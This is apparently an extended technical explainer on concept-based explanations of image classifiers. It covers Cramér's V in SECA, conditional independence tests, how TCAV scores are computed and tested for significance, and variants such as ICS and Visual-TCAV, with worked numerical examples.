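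One remedy is to calculate V separately within each true class. Among the 150 real ambulances, the network is right 90% of the time both with and without a blue sky, so V is 0. *Evaluating Model Bias Requires Characterizing its Mistakes* (2024) uses V this way to measure the association between a possible source of bias and a model's predictions. The method depends on the network making mistakes, because if it classified every ambulance correctly, there would be only one predicted class and no association to measure.

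Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, control for all the other concepts instead of only the true class. They test whether the prediction and a concept are conditionally independent, meaning unrelated once the other concepts are known. In their example of a network that recognises dogs, sticks may be associated with the prediction "dog" because dogs often carry them, but sticks add no information once one knows whether a tail and paws are present.

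A concept's value for an image is a continuous number, calculated by projecting the network's activations onto a vector that represents the concept, rather than an annotator's label. The test replaces this number with a random value that is plausible given the image's other concepts. If "stick" adds no information about the predictions beyond "tail" and "paws", the replacement values should have the same relation to the predictions as the real ones.

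Teneggi and Sulam frame the comparison as a series of bets. A bettor starts with one unit of money and repeatedly bets part of it that they can tell real values from replaced ones. If the concept adds nothing, the bets are fair, and the probability that the bettor's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. Reaching 20 units therefore counts as evidence that the concept matters. Testing several concepts at once raises the threshold. With 20 concepts, the bettor must reach 400 units for the first, 200 for the second and about 133 for the third.

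The number of bets the test needs also provides a ranking, because stronger dependence usually takes fewer bets to detect. On simulated data, the test took less time as the researchers strengthened the dependence. However, one version, which could detect only linear relations, never found the conditional dependence they had built in, no matter how strong they made it. They also note that they have no statistical guarantee for the number of bets, so the ranking has weaker support than the decision on whether a concept matters.

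The practical obstacle for SECA is the replacement step, which needs a good model of how concepts occur together. Teneggi and Sulam work with about 20 concepts. Estimating such a model for 78 visual elements from 300 annotated images would be much harder.

Conditional tests can also miss concepts that the network uses. In the experiment with dates and times, "hour" and "minute" appear together, so once an image is known to have one, learning that it has the other adds nothing. A test that takes all other concepts into account could dismiss both, whereas V ranks them joint first. Merging such near-duplicates before testing would be sensible.

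### The choice of images and saliency maps

V describes the images in the sample, so a different collection can produce a different ranking for the same network. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this problem in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* with a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They explained the network twice, once using images with labelled concepts from ADE20k and once using those from Pascal.

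They did not use V, but their simplest method, like V, needs only concept labels and predictions. It fits a regression that predicts the network's output from the concepts in each image. For the scene "hockey arena", the most important concepts were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but they were plaything and road with Pascal. For "corn field", "dog" was among the top concepts only with Pascal.

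The researchers suspect that differences in how often concepts occur are responsible. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images and 0.5% of ADE20k images. If two classes were equally common and dogs appeared in only one of them, the rarity formula would give a V of 0.37 at Pascal's frequency and 0.07 at ADE20k's. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using images similar to the network's training images. SECA's main experiments largely follow this advice, since its researchers fine-tuned most of the networks on the same datasets.

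SECA's rankings also depend on the saliency maps, because annotators record only what the maps highlight. Suppose every photograph shows a road, but the maps highlight it in 40% of predicted ambulances and 10% of predicted vans. The V for "road" would be 0.35, although the road is equally common in both classes. The difference may be evidence of what the network responds to, or an artefact of the maps.

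The results for D4 contain a likely example. A yellow day and year should appear in half the pictures of each sex, so their combination should have a V near 0. The reported value is 0.37, which is far too high to be chance in a sample of 300. This is probably because the maps highlighted the yellow date more often for one sex than the other.

Balayn and colleagues describe SECA as compatible with any method that highlights the relevant parts of an image, but they used only SmoothGrad, so their experiments do not show how much the ranking would change with another method.

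### The choice of labels

Splitting a concept into more specific ones makes each of them rarer, which lowers V. If shellfish appeared in 60% of lobster images and no shark images, its V in a comparison of the two classes would be 0.65. If annotators instead labelled half of the shellfish images "oyster" and the other half "shrimp", each of these concepts would have a V of 0.42.

Balayn and colleagues compared labels at three levels of detail for the fish task. With the broadest labels, "lobster" had a V of 0.95, "tench" 0.92 and "shark" 0.83. A developer learns little from these values except that the network looks at the animals. The middle level separated body parts and types of background, with values of 0.85 for "lobster claw", 0.70 for "water" and 0.46 for "food". The most detailed labels identified individual background objects, such as grass (0.58), trees (0.47) and plates (0.35).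 They recommend the middle level for checking a network and the most detailed level for deciding which training images to change. Varying the detail of colour labels made little difference.

Different annotators can also produce different lists. When crowd workers replaced the researchers as annotators for the fish task, the resulting concepts had a precision of only 0.48 and a recall of 0.61, measured against the researchers' most detailed annotations. V differed by 0.18 on average. The crowd workers still found the expected backgrounds, including water for sharks, grass for tench and plates for lobsters.

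The researchers attribute most of the disagreement to vocabulary. The workers wrote "oyster", "shrimp", "soup" and "liquid" where the researchers had written "shellfish" and "sauce", and the program that matched the two sets of terms often failed to connect them. Some of the workers' terms were more precise, such as "caudal fin" and "dorsal fin" instead of "fin". This convincingly explains the low precision and recall, but the rankings are still not interchangeable. A difference of 0.18 is enough to move a concept from the top of SECA's vehicle list, at 0.61, to about sixth place.

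Ramaswamy and colleagues also warn that people may label concepts the network can hardly recognise. They trained simple classifiers on the activations of an existing network and found that concepts were usually harder to learn than the scenes they were supposed to explain. For example, "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub" were all harder to learn than "bathroom". A high V for "bathtub" could therefore mean only that people see bathtubs in the images the network classifies as bathrooms.

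Detailed labels also make lists harder to use. In a study with 125 participants, Ramaswamy and colleagues found that people recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the explanation contained 8 concepts and 57% when it contained 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts in an explanation.

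## How is a TCAV score computed?

Computing a TCAV score requires the network's activations and gradients, not just the table of concepts and predictions used for Cramér's V. An analyst starts by collecting examples of the concept.

### From example images to a direction

The set of concept examples can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures from a search engine for each concept they tested on the class "dumbbell". They found that "arms" was the most important concept, which agreed with an earlier computer-generated picture of what such a network associates with dumbbells. That picture showed an arm holding one. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* reports that Broden, a labelled image collection used in many TCAV studies, has about 50 examples per concept on average.

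The analyst also needs a negative set, usually random images from the network's training data. Researchers who control the images can match the two sets more closely. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) inserted objects into scenes and learned the concept "dog" from 100 images with a dog and 100 without. The sets differed mainly in the dog, so the direction between them should represent the dog and not the scenery.

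The network then processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations at one layer. In many image networks, the activations form a grid with a list of numbers at each position. The analyst flattens this grid into one long list. The last convolutional layers of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, produce 2,048 numbers at each of 7 × 7 positions, or 100,352 activations per image.

Next, a linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and predicts "concept" if the total is above 0. The points where the total is 0 form a flat boundary. The weights form a vector that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept's side. This vector, scaled to a length of 1, is the concept activation vector (CAV).

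By default, the linear classifier in the original code is a support vector machine, which fits a boundary with a wide gap to the nearest examples on either side. Logistic regression is a common alternative. A simpler method subtracts the average activations of the negative set from those of the concept examples and needs no training. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* cites a measurement in which this method was about 46 times faster than logistic regression, and reports that the methods give very similar vectors.

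Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even two random ones. With 100 images and 100,000 activations per image, a flat boundary can almost always separate the sets perfectly, however the analyst divided the images. The classifier's accuracy on images held back from training is therefore a better check than its accuracy on the training images. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports typical accuracies of 80–95% and concentrates on CAVs with at least 90%.

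### From the direction to a score

Let f(x) be the activations that input x produces at the chosen layer, h the function that turns those activations into the logit of one class, and v the CAV. The conceptual sensitivity of the class to the concept, for input x, is

S(x) = lim(ε→0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

The middle expression takes the change in the logit when a step of length ε in the CAV's direction is added to the activations, and divides it by ε. "Lim" means the value that this ratio approaches as ε shrinks towards 0. The expression on the right gives the same value without any steps. ∇h is the gradient of the logit, and the dot means multiplying each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the CAV and adding up the products. The gradient does not depend on the concept, so the analyst can compute it once per image and reuse it for every CAV at that layer.

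The TCAV score is the fraction of inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV = (number of inputs x in X with S(x) > 0) / (number of inputs in X)

X is the set of inputs labelled with the class, so for the ambulance class it can include ambulances that the network mistakes for vans. SECA instead groups images by predicted class. The original notation adds subscripts for the concept, the class and the layer, because changing any of them can change the score.

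Both formulas use the logit, which can rise while the class's probability falls. Suppose a step raises the ambulance logit from 4.1 to 4.2 and the van logit from 1.3 to 1.6. The sensitivity for "ambulance" is positive, but the probability of "ambulance" falls from 94.3% to 93.1%. The same concept can have a high score for two competing classes.

### A worked example

Suppose a layer has only two activations, a₁ and a₂, and the rest of the network computes the logit h = 2a₁ − a₁a₂. The average activations are (3, 2) for the concept examples and (1.4, 0.8) for the negative set. The difference is (1.6, 1.2), which has length 2, so the subtraction method gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6).

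The gradient of h has entries 2 − a₂ and −a₁. For each input, the sensitivity is 0.8 times the first entry plus 0.6 times the second.

| Activations (a₁, a₂) | Gradient | Sensitivity | Positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (2, −1) | 1.0 | yes |
| (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.2 | yes |
| (2, 1) | (1, −2) | −0.4 | no |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0.8 | yes |
| (1, 2) | (0, −1) | −0.6 | no |

Three of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.6. Measuring the change in the logit over a small step gives nearly the same sensitivities. For the second input, a step of 0.01 moves the activations from (1, 1) to (1.008, 1.006) and raises the logit from 1 to about 1.002, so the sensitivity is about 0.2.

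The sensitivities vary because the product a₁a₂ makes the gradient depend on the activations. If the logit were 2a₁ − a₂, the gradient would be (2, −1) and the sensitivity 1.0 for every input, so the score would be 1. In real networks, a single CAV likewise always scores 0 or 1 at layers followed only by linear steps. Nicolson and colleagues do not use TCAV at such layers, which include the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50.

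### What scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 mean

A score of 1 means that a small step towards the concept would raise the logit for every input of the class. A score of 0.5 means that the step would raise the logit for half of them, so the concept does not consistently raise or lower it.

A TCAV score near 0 normally means that a small step in the concept's direction would lower the class logit for almost every input. This is a consistently negative influence, rather than a lack of influence. The score doesn't show how large the influence is, because it ignores the size of each change. For the class "striped triangles", for example, Nicolson and colleagues expected low scores for concepts whose presence makes the class less likely.

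Sorting concepts from highest to lowest score puts those that count heavily against the class at the bottom, below concepts with no consistent influence. To find every concept the network is sensitive to, an analyst should sort by distance from 0.5 instead.

The formula counts a sensitivity of exactly 0 as not positive. *α-TCAV* notes that a concept with zero sensitivity for every input therefore scores 0. If the sensitivity is 0 for 40% of the inputs and the rest are evenly split between positive and negative, the score is 0.3, which wrongly suggests a negative influence.

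### Testing for statistical significance

The score depends on which random images are in the negative set. In the worked example, a different set might have changed the CAV to (0.6, 0.8), and the score for the same five inputs would then have been 0.4 instead of 0.6.

Kim and colleagues deal with this by training many CAVs for each concept, typically 500, each against a different random set. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the mean score differs from 0.5:

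t = (mean score − 0.5) / (s / √n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of runs. The test is two-sided because a mean below 0.5 is as informative as one above it. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. They divide by 2, so a threshold of 0.05 would become 0.025. An analyst would have to divide by 20 for the correction to cover a list of 20 concepts.

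The test removed some misleading results in the experiments. "Dotted" had a high score for the class "zebra" at one layer of GoogLeNet, another image classifier, but failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept.

With 500 runs, however, even a small departure from 0.5 is statistically significant. Suppose the scores have a mean of 0.53 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error, s/√n, is about 0.009, so t is about 3.4 and the p-value is below 0.001. With 30 runs and the same mean and standard deviation, t would be only 0.8, even though the concept's influence is equally inconsistent in both cases. As with the chi-squared test in SECA, passing the test justifies keeping a concept on the list but doesn't justify ranking it highly.

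A more serious problem is that all 500 runs use the same concept examples. The test can show that these images give an average score other than 0.5, but a meaningless set of images would usually do the same. Suppose the gradient is the same for every input, and the analyst computes each CAV by subtracting the negative set's average activation from that of the concept examples. A run then scores 1 if the concept examples lie further along the gradient, on average, than the negative set, and 0 otherwise. If the concept examples are also a random set of the same size, their mean score over many runs is roughly the fraction of random sets that lie less far along the gradient than they do. That fraction is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so with 500 runs, about 90% of these meaningless concepts would pass the t-test.

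This may help to explain why TCAV's t-test had a false positive rate of 100% on the concepts considered in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021). According to the paper, the test underestimates how much the results for meaningless vectors vary, and these vectors do not follow a normal distribution. The paper instead proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the labels that mark which images are concept examples, trains a new CAV after each of 500 shuffles, and compares the real concept with the resulting spread. This test had a false positive rate of 0% on the same concepts. Extra shuffles describe the spread more precisely but do not narrow it, so running more of them does not by itself make a small departure significant.

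Later TCAV studies often compare a concept's scores with those of random concepts rather than with the fixed value 0.5. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)* (2023), a method that finds concepts automatically, includes a control group of CAVs trained on one random set against another. The expected score in this group is 0.5 because either order of the two sets is equally likely, and swapping them reverses the CAV and the sign of every sensitivity, which turns a score of 0.7 into 0.3.

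Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept and compare their scores with the random scores using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They accept a concept if the p-value is below 0.01, and judge whether its influence is positive or negative by comparing its score with the mean random score, which is often very close to 0.5.

This procedure is stricter than the original, partly because it uses fewer runs, but it would still accept more than a third of the meaningless concepts in the simplified case above. A safer check would treat several random sets exactly like the concept, each with its own repeated runs, and see whether the concept's mean score lies outside the range of the random sets' mean scores.

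### Relative TCAV

Related concepts such as "brown hair" and "black hair" often have similar CAVs, because when each is trained against random images, both directions mainly separate hair from everything else. In relative TCAV, the analyst instead trains the classifier to separate examples of one concept from examples of the other, then computes sensitivities and counts the positive ones as before. With three or more concepts, each can use the others as its negative set. Kim and colleagues describe doing this for "striped", with dotted and meshed textures together as the negative set.

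With the subtraction method, if both ordinary CAVs use the same negative set, subtracting one from the other cancels out that set's average. Before any scaling, the relative CAV is therefore the first concept's CAV minus the second's, and the relative sensitivity is the difference between the two ordinary sensitivities.

Suppose the sensitivity of every input is 0.3 for "striped" and 0.5 for "dotted". "Striped" then has an ordinary score of 1, but its score relative to "dotted" is 0. If the sensitivities were −0.1 and −0.5 instead, "striped" would have an ordinary score of 0 and a relative score of 1.

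Relative and ordinary TCAV scores do not belong in the same ranking. If "striped" scores 0.9 relative to "dotted" and "grass" has an ordinary score of 0.8, stripes do not necessarily matter more than grass. The two relative scores for a pair of concepts add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly 0, so one of them will be at least 0.5 even if both concepts count against the class.

Kim and colleagues used relative TCAV scores instead of ordinary ones in many of their experiments, including those on zebras and diabetic retinopathy. The high score for aneurysms in mild diabetic retinopathy was therefore probably relative to other diagnostic signs.

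They also compared colours for the class "fire engine", and both red and green scored high. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, interpret this as a bias towards countries where fire engines are red or green. That is plausible, but a relative score supports only the claim that green favours the class more than the other colours in the comparison do, and green might still lower the logit.

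### What the score assumes

Using a CAV assumes that a single direction in the layer's activations can represent the concept. If horizontal stripes moved the activations to one side of the random images and vertical stripes moved them to the other, no flat boundary could separate striped images from the rest, even if the network recognised both kinds perfectly. Mucsányi and colleagues warn that TCAV may not be applicable if a network does not separate the concepts well, as can happen in shallow networks. Low accuracy on held-out images is a sign of this problem. One alternative, concept activation regions, allows curved boundaries.

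The method also assumes that the concept is the main difference between the examples and the negative set, because the classifier can use any difference between them. If every example of "striped" is a close-up of fabric and the random images are mostly outdoor scenes, the CAV may partly represent fabric or close-ups. Kim and colleagues check what a CAV represents by sorting other images by their similarity to it. When they sorted pictures of stripes using a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits or ties that CEOs wear. A high score for "CEO" could therefore reflect a network's response to clothing.

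Some concepts are hard to separate because they occur together in the data. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on drawings in which red shapes were always triangles. They took their concept examples from the same kind of drawings, so the examples of "red" would have shown only red triangles. "Red" received high scores for the class "striped triangles", although the class did not depend on colour. The network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly, so it probably did not rely on red.

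TCAV's remaining assumption is that a tiny step towards a concept gives information about the concept's presence. Mucsányi and colleagues describe TCAV as replacing the later part of the network with a linear approximation around each input. This approximation can fail over longer distances. In the worked example, the average concept example lies 2 units from the average negative example. A step of that length along the CAV would raise the logit for only one of the five inputs, so the share would be 0.2 instead of 0.6. The method in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* lets the analyst choose the step size.

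Most photographs of zebras already show stripes, so a positive sensitivity means that making the activations even more "striped" would raise the logit, not that removing the stripes entirely would lower it.

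## What is lost by counting only the sign of the sensitivity?

The TCAV score ignores the size of each conceptual sensitivity, so it measures only how consistent the direction of a concept's influence is. A concept with a negligible effect can therefore rank above one with a large effect.

Suppose concept A has a sensitivity of 0.01 on all 100 images of a class, while concept B has a sensitivity of 5 on 90 images and −0.1 on the other 10. A has a TCAV score of 1.0 and B has 0.90, so A ranks first, even though B's mean sensitivity is about 450 times larger (4.49 compared with 0.01). *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example for the class "golf ball", where "grass" and "dimples" could have the same TCAV score even if one contributed far more to the prediction.

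Sensitivities have no known scale, so a value of 5 means little on its own, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best of both worlds*. The share of inputs with a positive sensitivity is easier to read, but it gives tiny sensitivities the same weight as large ones. Schrouff and colleagues trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, using images in which colour and orientation were unrelated. Recolouring a bar changed the network's output by only 0.0011 on average. The sensitivities to colour were smaller than those to orientation, yet colour passed TCAV's significance test in two of the three layers.

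### All or nothing at the last hidden layer

The sign is least informative at the last hidden layer, where the network usually computes each logit as a linear function of the activations:

h(a) = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Raising one activation changes the logit at a rate equal to that activation's weight, whatever the input. The gradient is therefore w for every input, and the sensitivity is always

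S(x) = w · v

where v is the CAV. If this number is positive, every input counts and the score is 1. Otherwise, no input counts and the score is 0.

*E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this result and notes that it usually holds for the average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet image classifiers. It does not hold for the layer just before the default output stage of RoBERTa, a language model, because that stage includes a nonlinear step.

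The average score over several CAVs can lie between 0 and 1, but at this layer it is the share of CAVs for which w · v is positive. Aslam and colleagues trained 30 CAVs for "necktie" at each of several layers in networks that classify celebrities' hair as blonde or not. At the last convolutional block of Inception-v3, which only linear steps follow, the CAVs from support vector machines had a mean score of 0.533 for the non-blonde class, with a standard deviation of 0.507. Sixteen CAVs scoring 1 and 14 scoring 0 would give these values. When the researchers calculated the CAVs by subtracting average activations instead, all 30 scored 1. The network was the same, so the difference reflects the stability of the CAVs, not the importance of neckties.

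The average also depends on the number of example images. *α-TCAV* models an input's sensitivity across CAVs as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ/√n, where n is the number of images used for each CAV. The expected share of positive values is

Φ( √n × μ/σ )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If √n × μ/σ is 1, the expected score is 0.84. With four times as many images it would be 0.98, although the network would respond to the concept exactly as before.

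Counting only the sign produces many ties at the top of a ranking, because as the CAVs become more stable, every concept with a positive μ approaches a score of 1, however small μ is. Schrouff and colleagues tested six concepts for the class "basketball" at the last layer of EfficientNet-B3, an image classifier. "Ball", "hoop", "floor" and "jersey" all scored 1, and the concepts for race and gender scored 0.91 and 0.85. A reader could easily conclude that a player's race matters almost as much as the ball. When the researchers used a measure that includes magnitude, the ball ranked first, then the hoop, then the floor and jersey. The scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of CAVs trained on shuffled labels, though the researchers caution that this does not prove the network is unbiased.

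*α-TCAV* breaks some ties by replacing each input's 0 or 1 with a graded value. In one version, this value is Φ(S/τ), where S is the input's sensitivity and τ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across CAVs. A sensitivity close to 0 relative to τ counts as about one half. However, multiplying the gradient by 100 multiplies both S and τ by 100 and leaves the score unchanged. The graded score therefore measures confidence that the influence is positive, and concept A could still outrank concept B.

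### Influences that have levelled off

Even the size of a sensitivity can mislead, because it is only the slope at a single point. Suppose c is the amount of "stripes" in an image's activations, and the zebra logit is 5c until c reaches 1, then stays at 5. For a photograph with c = 2, the sensitivity is 0, so TCAV does not count it as positive. Yet removing the stripes would lower the logit from 5 to 0.

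A longer step towards the concept, as in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, would not reveal the effect either, because the logit is flat in that direction too. This problem especially affects TCAV because images of a class usually already contain its typical concepts.

Integrated gradients, a 2017 method for measuring the importance of pixels, addresses this problem. It averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input, then multiplies the average by the distance between them. In the example, the line runs from c = 0 to c = 2, and the slope is 5 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope is 2.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 5, the full effect of the stripes. In practice, a program approximates the average from many points along the line. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026) uses between 50 and 300.

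*Contrastive Pretraining for Visual Concept Explanations of Socioeconomic Outcomes* (2024) uses integrated gradients with TCAV because plain gradients are too local, but still defines the score as the percentage of images with a positive sensitivity. Integrated gradients help where the model's output levels off, but the score still ignores how large each sensitivity is.

### Averaging the sensitivities

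The simplest way to include magnitude is to average the sensitivities:

mean sensitivity = (sum of S(x) over all inputs in X) / (number of inputs in X)

Kim and colleagues mention a magnitude-based measure as an alternative to their count of positive sensitivities. It requires no extra gradients, and at the last hidden layer it equals w · v, which can separate concepts that all have a TCAV score of 1. In the experiment with coloured bars, where colour was known to be irrelevant, this measure would have ranked colour lower because the sensitivities to it were smaller.

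*CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, compares explanations with measured causal effects of concepts, and its version of TCAV uses the raw sensitivity instead of the count. The two measures have different scales, because the causal effects are differences between probabilities and lie between −1 and 1, while the sensitivity of a logit can have any size. *CEBaB* therefore applies the tanh function, which maps every sensitivity into that range but compresses large values. For example, tanh turns sensitivities of 3 and 6 into 0.995 and 0.99999, so the highest scores are nearly tied again.

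Concepts can also differ in scale. A sensitivity is the change in the logit per unit of distance along the CAV, but the distance between images with and without the concept varies from concept to concept. Suppose "red" has a sensitivity of 2 and red images lie 0.5 units from other images along its CAV, while "wheel" has a sensitivity of 0.5 and a gap of 4 units. "Red" ranks first by sensitivity, but if the sensitivities stayed constant, crossing the gap would raise the logit by about 1 for "red" and 2 for "wheel".

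Averaging can also hide strong influences. If a concept has a sensitivity of 5 on half the images and −5 on the other half, its mean sensitivity is 0, the same as for a concept with no influence. A histogram of the sensitivities would show the difference.

### Integrated conceptual sensitivity

Schrouff and colleagues combine integrated gradients with CAVs. Their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) for an input x is

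ICS(x) = [ (f(x) − a′) · v ] × ∫₀¹ ∇h( a′ + t(f(x) − a′) ) · v dt

Here f(x) is the input's activations, a′ is the baseline's activations, and h is usually the class probability, not the logit. The first factor is the distance between the input and the baseline along the CAV. The integral is the average sensitivity on the line between them, with t running from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The global score is the mean ICS over the class's images.

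One of their baselines, concept-forgetting, subtracts a fixed amount λ of the concept from the activations, so a′ = f(x) − λv. The formula then reduces to h(f(x)) − h(a′), which is how much the class probability falls when the analyst removes that amount of the concept. This is close to an intervention, but on the activations rather than the image.

The researchers tested ICS on pairs of networks, one trained to predict a concept and the other on a task to which the concept was irrelevant. They subtracted the concept's score in the second network from its score in the first. For TCAV, the ideal contrast is 0.5, because a relevant concept should score 1 and an irrelevant one 0.5. For ICS, the contrast should be positive and as large as possible.

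For the coloured bars, the contrast was calculated for two concepts at three layers each. With TCAV, the median contrast was 0 in three of the six cases and 0.93 or 1 in the other three, because scores for irrelevant concepts tended to be 0 or 1. With ICS and a black baseline image, the medians ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, and no 95% interval extended below 0.27.

Results were more mixed for scene photographs with objects pasted into them. At the last layer of ResNet-50, ICS with the concept-forgetting baseline had median contrasts of 0.73 to 0.92 and narrow intervals, while the TCAV intervals ran from 0 to 1 for four of the six concepts. In an earlier layer, the TCAV medians were between 0.37 and 0.70, fairly close to the ideal, but their intervals were wide. The ICS contrasts for the three objects were below 0.1, with intervals that included 0.

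The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. At the last layer, the median ICS contrasts were:

| Concept | Concept-forgetting (λ = 100) | Black image | Maximally uncertain prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboo forest | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.03 |
| Bedroom | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Bowling alley | 0.83 | 0.19 | 0.05 |
| Backpack | 0.75 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Dog | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Bird | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.06 |

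"Bamboo forest" has the largest contrast with the first two baselines and the smallest with the third, while "bird" moves from last place to first. The baseline can therefore change the order as well as the scale, although these values do not rank concepts for one class.

The baseline can even change what the sign means. For the last layer of a two-class network, with a baseline at which the predicted probability p is 0.5, the formula reduces to

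ICS(x) = cos²θ × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the CAV and the weights w. Squaring the cosine removes its sign, so a concept that counts against the class gets a positive ICS whenever p is above 0.5. The image has less of that concept than the baseline, and its absence favours the class. With the concept-forgetting baseline, the same concept would have a negative ICS. Squaring also shrinks the score of a poorly estimated CAV. If cos θ is 0.2 and p is 0.98, the ICS is only about 0.02.

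Wide layers make this shrinkage worse because many directions can separate the example images. When the researchers reduced the number of training images per activation from 30 to 0.1 in the experiment with bars, the contrast fell from 45% to 15%. λ is also hard to choose, because a small value makes every score close to 0 and a large one can make every direction seem relevant. The scores of different concepts may not add up to the change in the prediction. The researchers used about 50 gradients per image, while TCAV needs one, although a few baselines have formulas that avoid the integral.

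ICS gives a graded value for each image. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a network would classify images as zebras. Those who saw no explanations were right 69% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw only global scores and 82% for those who also saw ICS values for each image.

### Visual-TCAV

De Santis and colleagues developed Visual-TCAV, which estimates how much of a class's logit comes from a concept and where in the image the concept appears. It works on layers whose activations form feature maps, each a grid showing one kind of activation at every position in the image.

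The method computes a CAV by subtracting average activations, then averages it over positions to get one weight per feature map. A weighted sum of an image's feature maps gives a concept map, which is bright where the network recognises the concept. Integrated gradients then estimate how much each activation contributes to the class logit, using activations of 0 as the baseline. Finally, the method combines the three:

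attribution = Σ over positions [ M × Σ over feature maps (p × IG) ]

M is the brightness of the concept map at a position, p is the weight of a feature map, and IG is the contribution of that feature map's activation at that position. The method rescales M and p to run from 0 to 1 and scales the contributions so they sum to at most 1. For example, if two feature maps contribute 0.4 and 0.2 at a position, their weights are 1 and 0.25, and the concept map's brightness is 0.8, that position adds 0.8 × (0.4 + 0.05) = 0.36 to the attribution. Averaging the attribution over images gives a global score.

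In one image, the network mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. A TCAV score could show that dalmatian predictions are sensitive to spots, but not how much the spots contributed to this mistake.

To test the method, De Santis and colleagues trained five networks to recognise cucumbers, taxis and zebras. They added a coloured letter tag to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images, with a different letter for each class. They then tested the networks on 200 images per class with the wrong tags. If a network's accuracy fell, the tags mattered more than the objects; otherwise, the objects mattered more.

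The attributions closely followed these changes in accuracy for cucumbers and zebras. The network trained only on tagged images had learned to classify any image without a "C" or "T" tag as a zebra, so the "Z" tag correctly had an attribution of almost 0. The TCAV scores for the objects were very similar in the first four networks, even though the objects' importance relative to the tags varied considerably.

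TCAV did not quite fail here, because its scores reflected the first four networks' ability to recognise the objects without tags. On images without tags, these networks were 95–97% accurate, compared with 36% for the fifth. The attributions also showed how much the networks relied on this ability when a tag was present.

Visual-TCAV rescales each concept's weights so that the largest is 1, which can make a poorly defined concept look as strong as a clear one. Attributions for overlapping concepts can include the same contributions, so they should not be added together. For networks with more than two classes, the method discards negative contributions, so it cannot identify concepts that count against a class.

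It is also slower than TCAV because it uses 300 steps for each integral. A global explanation from 200 images and seven layers took 5 to 30 minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card. *ConEx* (2026) criticises the method for requiring people to choose the concepts and collect example images, which TCAV also requires. It also criticises the method for building its concept vectors from whole images, which can include much besides the concept.

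## How much does a TCAV score depend on the examples and the layer?

A TCAV score describes a network's response to one CAV at one layer, and the analyst chooses both the example images and the layer. Different choices can change a concept's score and sometimes move it to the other side of 0.5. *ICON decomposition* reports that small changes to a concept's training examples can shift its importance substantially, and that adjacent layers of the same network often give inconsistent scores. Averaging over repeated runs reduces the random part of this variation, but not the part that arises because the CAVs represent different things.

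### Random negative sets

Analysts usually have few concept examples but can draw as many random images as they like. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* studies this situation mathematically by keeping the concept examples fixed and letting N, the number of random examples, grow. For logistic regression, the result is

√N × (v_N − v_∞) → Normal(0, Σ)

v_N is the CAV from N random examples, before any scaling, and v_∞ is the vector it approaches as N grows. Σ contains variances and covariances that do not depend on N. The variance of the CAV therefore falls in proportion to 1/N, so using ten times as many random images reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical error to about a third. The proof assumes that the CAV approaches a fixed vector.

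To test the result, the researchers computed 50 CAVs at each of several values of N between 10 and 300, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance fell roughly as 1/N for all of these models, whether the CAVs came from logistic regression, support vector machines or subtraction. *α-TCAV* describes the same rate.

An input's sensitivity is a weighted sum of the CAV's entries, so its variance also falls as 1/N. But in many of the experiments, the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off, even though the CAVs kept getting more stable.

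The researchers attribute this to "borderline points", inputs whose sensitivity is close to 0. Suppose an image's sensitivity varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2/√N, where N is the number of random images. If the sensitivity approaches 0.2 as N grows, it has the wrong sign in 31% of runs with 25 random images but only 2% with 400. If it approaches 0, it is positive in half the runs for any N. These sign changes do not cancel out across images, because all the images in a run share one CAV and similar images tend to change sign together.

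Few real photographs should have a limit of exactly 0, so the variance would probably start falling again with enough random images. But at the sample sizes in these experiments, a limit close to 0 is enough to keep a score unstable.

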